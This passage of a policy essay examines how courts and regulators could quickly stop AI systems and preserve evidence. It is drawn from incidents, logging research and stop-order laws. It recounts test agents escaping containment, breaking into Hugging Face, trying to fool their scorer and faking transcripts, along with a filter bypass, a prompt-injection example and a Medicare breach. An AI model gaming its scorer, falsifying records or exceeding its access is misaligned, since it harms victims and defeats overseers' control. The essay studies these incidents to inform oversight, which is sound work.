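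A regulator with black-box access, meaning it sees only the outputs, can show that the assistant keeps promoting the fraud but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what the firm gave it. By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has changed the model.

Nobody has tested this scheme on a set of real investigations, and even the full-access techniques often give only approximate results for large models. The scheme ranks levels of access by how well each lets an investigator explain the cause, but explaining the cause matters less for an urgent order. Offlimits, for example, won its order against xAI in Amsterdam with access only to Grok's outputs.

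The cause does affect which order to make. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, excessive access or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

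An agent might send private data to a stranger because a web page contained an instruction to do so, a filter missed the instruction, and the agent treated it as a request from its user. Activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools help an investigator separate these causes. Cutting the agent's access to email may be enough if the web page was the main problem, but if the main problem was the model, every business using it may face the same risk.

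Sometimes even the developer doesn't know why a system behaved as it did. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. A body handling urgent cases should therefore not have to identify the cause before it orders a temporary halt.

Ezell and colleagues also consider an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, useful evidence of why an attack succeeded. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, does not accept such reasoning as evidence of a cause, because it may not match what drove the behavior. A tribunal should preserve the reasoning as a lead, then look for actions that fit it.

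### Why rerunning the model settles little

Giving an AI model the same prompt again may not reproduce what it did, because most models choose their words partly at random. The documents and websites it consults may also have changed, and the provider may have updated the model or sent the request to a different one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each observed behavior to the exact model version, settings and documents behind it. The EU's AI Act points toward such records but does not define them.

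Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 200 runs. If an investigator reruns it 100 times, the chance of seeing no harm is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence about what happened in the original incident. A rerun that reproduces the harm shows that the system is capable of it, which may justify stopping it briefly, but doesn't prove that the system caused the incident.

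Investigators can instead replay a run from stored responses, without calling the live model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, tested software that does this. It made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, because the software did not yet substitute stored tool responses. An agent's run is therefore hard to replay without the responses it received from its tools.

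Groups of agents create another problem. Investigators often test for a cause by removing one element and checking whether the harm still occurs. If several agents could each have finished an attack, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and each appears blameless. Sardianos and colleagues measure this with

ρ = (V − sum of v) / V

V is the probability that removing the whole group prevents the harm, and each v is the probability that removing one agent alone prevents it. Suppose removing all three agents always prevents the harm, while removing any single agent prevents it 5% of the time. Then ρ = (1 − 3 × 0.05) / 1 = 0.85, so the harm came mostly from the combination. If one agent is decisive and the others are irrelevant, ρ is 0. When ρ is high, a stop order should cover the operator's whole run, because stopping one agent would be nearly useless.

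### What a tamper-evident log proves

An operator with something to hide could edit its logs before handing them over. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each log entry includes a cryptographic hash of the previous entry, the same kind of hash that platforms use to recognize exact copies of a file. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
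|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent requests a $500 refund | None | a41c |
| 2 | 09:01 Manager approves $500 | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | 09:02 Agent pays $5,000 | 7e09 | d2b6 |

Suppose the company later changes entry 2 to "Manager approves $5,000". The hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the 7e09 stored in entry 3. The company could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, unless it had already given the latest one to an outsider. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes publishing hashes on a blockchain while the company keeps the sensitive records. A trusted timestamping service could be used instead.

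Checking such records takes almost no time. In *A2A-ForensicTrace*, Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026) ran 240 tests of a verifier for exchanges between agents. The verifier made the expected finding in all 120 tests with a planted problem and raised no false alarm in the other 120. It typically took less than two milliseconds.

But an intact chain does not show that the record was true or complete. If the manager never approved anything and the software wrote a false entry at 09:01, the chain will preserve that entry. If the agent made a second payment through a channel nobody logged, the chain will still verify. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will catch. In its tests, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or tool but covered only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for.

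Sardianos and colleagues would put the recorder beyond the agents' reach and number its entries, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap. Before starting the system, the operator would also publish a signed statement of what it will record. A tribunal could then distinguish lost records from records that nobody promised to keep. Requiring this of powerful agents would impose little burden. It would not reveal a channel that the operator did not know about. To find one, an investigator would need someone else's records for comparison.

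### When an AI reads the logs

An agent can produce more text in a night than a duty judge could read in a year, so investigators increasingly have AI models read the logs. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such models make only claims that the evidence supports.

Researchers studied 64 actions by agents in a simulated bank. In one, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3" as its source. The log showed that the number appeared in the bill, but only a separate table showed that "in-3" meant the bill. The researchers gave the logs to two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without that table, and asked which record the agent had cited.

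In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer properly without the table, and the right response was to say so.

| Response in those 28 cases | Sonnet, no table | Luna, no table | Sonnet, with table | Luna, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Supported finding | 0 | 0 | 24 | 21 |
| Unsupported finding | 26 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

Of the unsupported answers, 22 of Sonnet's 26 and 12 of Luna's 21 were guesses that matched the full record, which makes the problem harder to notice. Agreement between the models is also weak reassurance, since they gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up the table handled all 64 cases properly, declining to answer when it should.

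The study covers one simulated setting, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so stronger setups may do better. A guess that is right 22 times in 26 might justify a brief interim order when the harm is severe, provided the judge knows it is a guess. A rapid body should require every AI-written finding to cite the records that support it, and should have an ordinary program check those citations where possible.

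### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face was the first to notice when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines. After the analysis, Hugging Face still did not know whose model had attacked it.

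OpenAI had more evidence but had not connected it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of agents escaping their test environments. According to OpenAI's technical report, around late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced an alert to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage, but resumed the tests on July 7.

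The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about other agent activity prompted a new investigation. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

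Perez counts the four days to attribution from Hugging Face's public disclosure. Attribution took seven days from the end of the attack, and nine from the first command the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers. A rapid body could probably have shortened this. On July 16 it could have sent the stolen credentials and suspicious account names, under seal, to the few companies that test very capable hacking agents, and ordered each to search its files. Once someone compared two companies' records, they found a match within a day.

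The explanation of the attack changed as well. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still describes agents looking for material and solutions relevant to their tasks. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to study the scorer.

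The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but they could not assume the transcripts were accurate. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and had worked on ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of tool use. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler fakes and found none, but could not rule them out.

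Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained enough control to alter it. Wijk and colleagues thought material changes were unlikely because they saw no successful edits and little reason for agents to make any.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read this material, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one analysis reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have caught them. They also could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

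The broad account is still convincing, because the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's records support one another. But access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company set the scope, could redact nonpublic information, and first offered two days on its premises, which it later extended to six. Fuller data from the later visits led to substantial revisions. The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 in free model access, and they acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

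### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare breach

Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it noticed the attack. When a victim doesn't notice an attack, a rapid body depends on the company responsible to report it. Brömme sets out the main European reporting deadlines, which the table compares with those in California and New York.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
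| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Generally 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
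| EU NIS2 directive | Operators of essential and important services | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Makers of digital products | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice |

The two cybersecurity laws are the only ones in the table with a 24-hour deadline for serious incidents in general. Their short first warning is a sensible model for AI because a company can send it before understanding what happened. A 15-day deadline is too long for an agent that is still running. An amendment has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

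Narrow definitions can matter more than the number of days. California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

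No Australian court or regulator, however fast its procedures, could order anyone to stop the agent or save its logs until someone told the authorities. Evidence may also disappear during such a delay. If a portal deletes its access logs after 60 days, every entry from June is gone by the end of August.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't help if the company isn't looking for one. Developers testing capable agents should have to monitor outgoing connections and review alerts promptly. As soon as they learn that an agent has entered a computer, they should also tell its owner, who can preserve records that the developer doesn't have.

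### What a preservation order should name

Perez found that none of the forty governance instruments in his survey fully specifies what an operator must preserve after a stop. A rapid body would have to put those details in its order. An instruction to "keep all relevant evidence" leaves the operator to decide what is relevant while its engineers are wiping machines to remove an intruder. The order should name:

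- the companies that must comply, including cloud hosts and outside services the agent used;
- the agent or test run, any known accounts and server names, and the exact period in a stated time zone;
- full prompts, standing instructions, retrieved documents, outputs and any written reasoning;
- tool calls with their results, messages between agents, and human approvals;
- permissions, settings, the model version, and a copy of the model that an investigator can later run in isolation;
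- the tables that link identifiers such as "in-3" to actual records;
- a deadline for each item, starting with whatever will disappear first.

The operator should also suspend automatic deletion, send hashes of the preserved files to the rapid body, and list anything missing or never recorded. Engineers should copy affected machines before rebuilding them if they can do so without letting the agent continue. If they can't, they should contain the agent first and record what they destroyed in the process.

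A preservation order needs much less proof than an order to halt a system. Suppose keeping the files would harm the operator by 1 unit and losing them would harm the applicant by 50. Under Posner's formula, the judge should grant the order if the applicant has more than about a 2% chance of being right. If the operator might delete the files, the judge can issue the order without first notifying the operator.

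The burden grows quickly if the order covers other people's data. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, but it had to keep new logs until late September. An order limited to one test run and two weeks of records would affect far fewer people. The order should also keep the files sealed, since they may contain working passwords and instructions for repeating the attack.

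## Who can order an AI system to stop today?

A stop order can cut off all of an operator's customers, while a preservation order only takes up some of its storage space. Few countries have a law written for issuing stop orders against AI systems, but in June 2026 the US government used an export law to stop two of the world's most capable models.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters passed risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable that got past its filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how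 to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both versions |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from the Commerce Department reaches Anthropic |
| June 12, 9:59 p.m. | One user's access to Fable 5 ends |
| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | A second letter lets "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 |
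| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 9:59 p.m. entry comes from Willison (2026), a software developer who was querying Fable about once a minute that evening. Based on that entry, the withdrawal came a little over four and a half hours after the order, sooner than any court or tribunal described so far could have ruled.

The letter imposed an export restriction that required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone worldwide.

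The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that a certain transaction now requires a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about users linked to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

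Neither fits well. A person who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

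### The reasons given and withheld

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and officials described the bypass to the company only verbally. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and argued that other public models could find them too. It said that companies could hardly release any new model if a finding like this justified a recall. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts."

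The government's case came mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* says it is unclear why Commerce singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, so some observers suspected a political motive.

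Anthropic got its models back after training a new filter with the government's help. By Anthropic's own figures, the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing. No list of conditions from Commerce is public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic got its models back because it fixed the bypass or because it made these promises.

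### What a neutral adjudicator would have needed to decide

Much of the dispute was about whether the bypass let people do anything they could not already do with another public model. A few engineers could have tested this overnight. Anthropic later ran the comparison and reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an adjudicator could have had a government laboratory repeat the test before the weekend was over.

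The severity of the bypass also depended on how many kinds of attack it allowed, how much skill it required, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on these points and on the new capability they give an attacker. An adjudicator could use the same scale, but a company should not score its own failures.

An adjudicator should also have considered a narrower order. Fable already sent some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so Commerce could have told Anthropic to send all of them there while engineers examined the report. That would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using the model. The adjudicator would have needed to know whether officials had asked for a fix, as Sacks said, and how long they had given Anthropic to make one. Anthropic could have explained, before the order took effect, that it couldn't separate foreign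 users from American ones.

The government's fear of a working cyber weapon was serious enough to justify stopping a commercial service for a few days on thin evidence, but the controls lasted 18 days. For the first 14, they also kept Mythos 5 from organizations that were using it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

No neutral person had to review the order at any point. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The export statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but those cases are harder to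 win.

Legion, a litigation-technology startup with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23 over losing access to Anthropic's Fable AI model, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case was known by early December.

Anthropic's other dispute with the government suggests how long a full ruling might have taken. In late February and early March 2026, the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge struck down the designation on August 27, nearly six months later, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record justifying the designation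 "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At that speed, a ruling on the Fable letter would have arrived in December, five months after the models came back.

The government can also get a company to hold back a model without ordering it to. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, under protest. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for such models in August but did not publish it. The Center considers the framework voluntary in name only. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, so such pressure is even harder to review than the Fable letter.

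### What AI laws allow

Perez, who counted AI incidents and found that most harmful systems kept running, also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. He looked for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to stop. Only seven contain a binding version of any of these: the EU's AI Act, two Korean statutes, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese rules, and California's AI Transparency Act.

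The count of seven in forty slightly understates how common these powers are. Thirteen of the forty are similar statutes on companion chatbots from twelve American states, and counting them as one would make it seven in 28. Perez also excluded laws on activities that merely use AI, such as driving, where regulators can often suspend an operator. More importantly, only three of the seven, the EU's Act, Korea's older statute and Vietnam's law, provide for stopping a system that is already running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or a customer's right to use it.

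The main public powers in those three laws work as follows.

| Power | Who can use it | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 79 | National market surveillance authority | A risky system breaks the Act | At most 15 working days for the company to fix, withdraw or recall it |
| EU AI Act, article 82 | National market surveillance authority | A high-risk system obeys the Act but is still dangerous | No fixed deadline |
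| EU AI Act, article 93 | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary for a general-purpose model | No fixed deadline |
| Korea, article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Perez reports none |
| Vietnam, article 12 of the Law on Artificial Intelligence | Competent state agency | A serious incident, "when necessary" | Perez reports none |

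The European powers suit a defective product better than an emergency. Under article 79, the authority first has to evaluate the system and find a violation. It can then set a short deadline for the company to act, but it may allow up to 15 working days (three weeks), which is longer than the whole Fable shutdown. If the company does nothing, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 82 fills a gap by covering systems that meet every requirement but can still hurt people. Both powers have applied since August 2026, but the Act's main duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so authorities have little to enforce against those systems yet.

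Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model such as Fable. It lets the Commission require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but only the people supervising the system may use it, not a public authority.

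Korea's trigger is the best suited to an emergency because an official needs to find only that harm is imminent, not that anyone has broken a rule. But the head of any central agency can make the request to a developer, provider or user, who may refuse for "good cause." Because no agency is clearly in charge, two could give conflicting instructions, or each could wait for another to act. The power covers only danger to lives and bodies, so it probably would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. Korea's newer AI statute, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

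Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national ones. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026, officials can act on a risk of serious harm before any incident. This broader power lasts only for a grace period of 12 months for most systems and 18 months in health care, education and finance. It would make more sense to keep it permanently.

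China's rules let regulators suspend a generative AI service, usually after the provider has refused to correct a problem. The firmest deadline in American AI law for cutting off a system is in California's law, which requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's provenance labels.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU has gone further and banned nudification apps outright, with the ban taking effect in December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the date as December 2 and reports that the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

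A ban saves time because lawmakers have already decided that the product is too harmful to sell. An authority using article 79 only has to show that an undressing app is of the forbidden kind, without weighing its benefits against the damage. The maximum fine is also much larger for a prohibited practice: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban is easy to enforce against an app that advertises undressing. Enforcing it against a general image generator whose safeguards sometimes fail is much harder, because an authority would face the kind of argument over test results that took five weeks to resolve in the Amsterdam case about Grok. An authority that has to evaluate the system first and then give the company up to 15 working days may be no quicker than the court. The ban is too new to have an enforcement record.

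### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the first American law that would let a public authority stop a running AI system. Lieu argued that the government has no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world."

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require certain companies to be able to stop an AI model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The bill covers companies that offer others AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year.

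The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
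- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of these do not require deaths or financial losses, which is a strength. By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

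Suppose the secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its activity data, notify users where possible, and confirm that it has obeyed. It has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, so a company that used its full 48 hours might wait until the following Monday for a decision. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

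The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington. It has 60 days from the order to file, but the court has no deadline to rule. The bill's main weakness is that nobody independent has to review the order by a set date, because reconsideration comes from the official who gave it. France's one-hour removal orders for terrorist content survived constitutional review partly because a judge had to decide any challenge within 72 hours. H.R. 9917 sets no such deadline, although shutting down a model used by millions of people would have much larger effects than removing one video.

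The bill also would not have fitted either of the summer's best-known cases neatly. In Amazon's bypass, a person got around Fable's filters, which is not clearly on the bill's list of triggers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Tom's Hardware observed that the bill's exception for structured testing might exclude an identical event. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but nobody should have to argue over that definition during an attack.

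The revenue test has a similar problem. It counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, so, read literally, it could exempt a company's newest model, which is often its most dangerous. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when Commerce acted. The department could fix the test when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days and every year after that.

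The bill requires orders to be proportionate to the incident, but the secretary does not have to try a restriction before a shutdown. This is looser than Lieu's description of the bill as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The department must consider a system of graduated steps when it writes the rules, but it does not have to adopt one.

Lieu introduced the bill on July 23 with Moran as its only cosponsor, and the House sent it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. By early December, there was no sign that it had advanced. If it has not passed by January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

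### Grounding the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have much more practice with stop orders. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the model on March 11, European regulators on March 12, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on March 13. The FAA's order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

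The FAA acted before anyone had established why the second aircraft crashed, based on early evidence that the two flights had behaved similarly. Investigators later traced the crashes to automated flight-control software that relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down, and to weaknesses in pilot training and in the FAA's own certification of the aircraft.

The grounding order set no date for the aircraft's return. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, 20 months later, and issued a directive listing what airlines had to do to each aircraft "before further flight," including installing new software. The return therefore depended on removing the danger, and anyone could read the requirements. In the Fable case, the public learned about the repair mainly from the company that made it.

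The MAX is also an example of a wrongful refusal to order a stop. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and 157 people died in a second crash, in Ethiopia. A regulator that works closely with a manufacturer can be too slow to stop that manufacturer's products.

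A regulator can sometimes leave a product in use while its maker fixes it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their driver-assistance system by sending them a software update, and the cars stayed on the road. Providers could fix many AI services the same way. But an update takes time to write and test, so a regulator may need to restrict the dangerous function in the meantime.

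### A blanket moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the industry, sued along with other companies. A federal judge blocked the moratorium in June, less than four weeks after it began. In Hornbeck v. Salazar, he objected to a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and found that Interior had not justified assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

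The Interior Department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay more than $500,000 in legal fees. In 2013 an appeals court reversed the contempt ruling because the judge's injunction had prohibited only the first moratorium. By then drilling had long since resumed, but rigs had left the Gulf and two drilling companies had gone bankrupt.

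The judge's objection was sound as a general rule, though an agency facing an uncontrolled oil spill had good reason to be cautious about similar rigs. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX because they all ran the same software. Copies of one AI model have even more in common, so a serious fault in one is a good reason to restrict them all. Stopping every advanced model after one company's accident would be more like the drilling moratorium, unless there was evidence that the others shared the fault.

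The second moratorium shows how an agency could undercut a court's remedy. If a court lifted a stop order and the agency could issue a nearly identical one the same day, without new evidence or a better explanation, winning in court would help the developer very little.

### Why stopping an agent can take several firms

No single owner controls an AI agent the way an airline controls its aircraft, which it can leave parked to obey a grounding order. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to buy stock. The agent's program runs on a cloud company's server, sends requests to a model on its developer's machines, places orders on suppliers' websites, and pays through a bank. Perez identifies six places to halt such a system.

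| Where to stop it | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Instructions the model has already given may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | The business using the agent | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or a cloud company | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
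| The servers running the model | Developer | The program keeps running, with requests to its tools already under way |
| The computer chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who buys chips, not what they run |
| The power supply | Data center or electricity company | The cut may damage the logs that investigators need |

If a regulator orders only the developer to act, the agent's program could switch to another company's model, and if it orders only the retailer, a copy of the program may keep running on a different server. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared software repository, which adds a seventh place to the list, and one that outsiders would not have known to close.

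Perez found no law in force that provides for action at several of these places at once, and none that covers the servers, chips or power supply. Under the EU's Act, a business that suspects danger must suspend its own use and notify others, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. H.R. 9917 is stronger on this point because it requires the company to confirm that it has obeyed and the government to check. It still gives the secretary no power over a cloud company that only rents out the server.

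The order of steps in a shutdown also matters. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Stopping an AI agent that manages a chemical plant or a hospital's medicine supply could also cause harm, so someone would have to take over before a regulator cut it off.

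Even a complete stop does not undo what an AI system has already done. If the retailer's agent makes one mistaken payment a minute and everyone complies with the order two hours after the first, about 120 payments will already have been made. Stopping the agent also doesn't retract emails or restore altered records. The bank may be able to recall some of the payments if it hears about them the same day, but somebody has to give it a list, and the suppliers who received the money may object.

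## How should a rapid body for AI incidents be built?

To stop the retailer's agent and recover its payments, someone would have to instruct a developer, a cloud company and a bank on the same night. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give that job to a new tribunal, judges in existing courts, a regulator or private panels.

### A specialist tribunal

In *Law at the speed of innovation*, an essay for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Colorado federal magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell argues that generalist judges with crowded dockets cannot study every new technology that comes before them. Her main model for an AI tribunal is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which Congress created in 1970. The US Labor Department inspects workplaces and issues citations, and the commission's judges only decide disputes about those citations. The same split would keep an AI tribunal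 from judging its own investigations.

She doubts that this structure is broad enough for AI and suggests two lighter versions. One tribunal would hear only parties who agreed to use it. The other would answer technical questions for ordinary courts, but its answers would not bind them.

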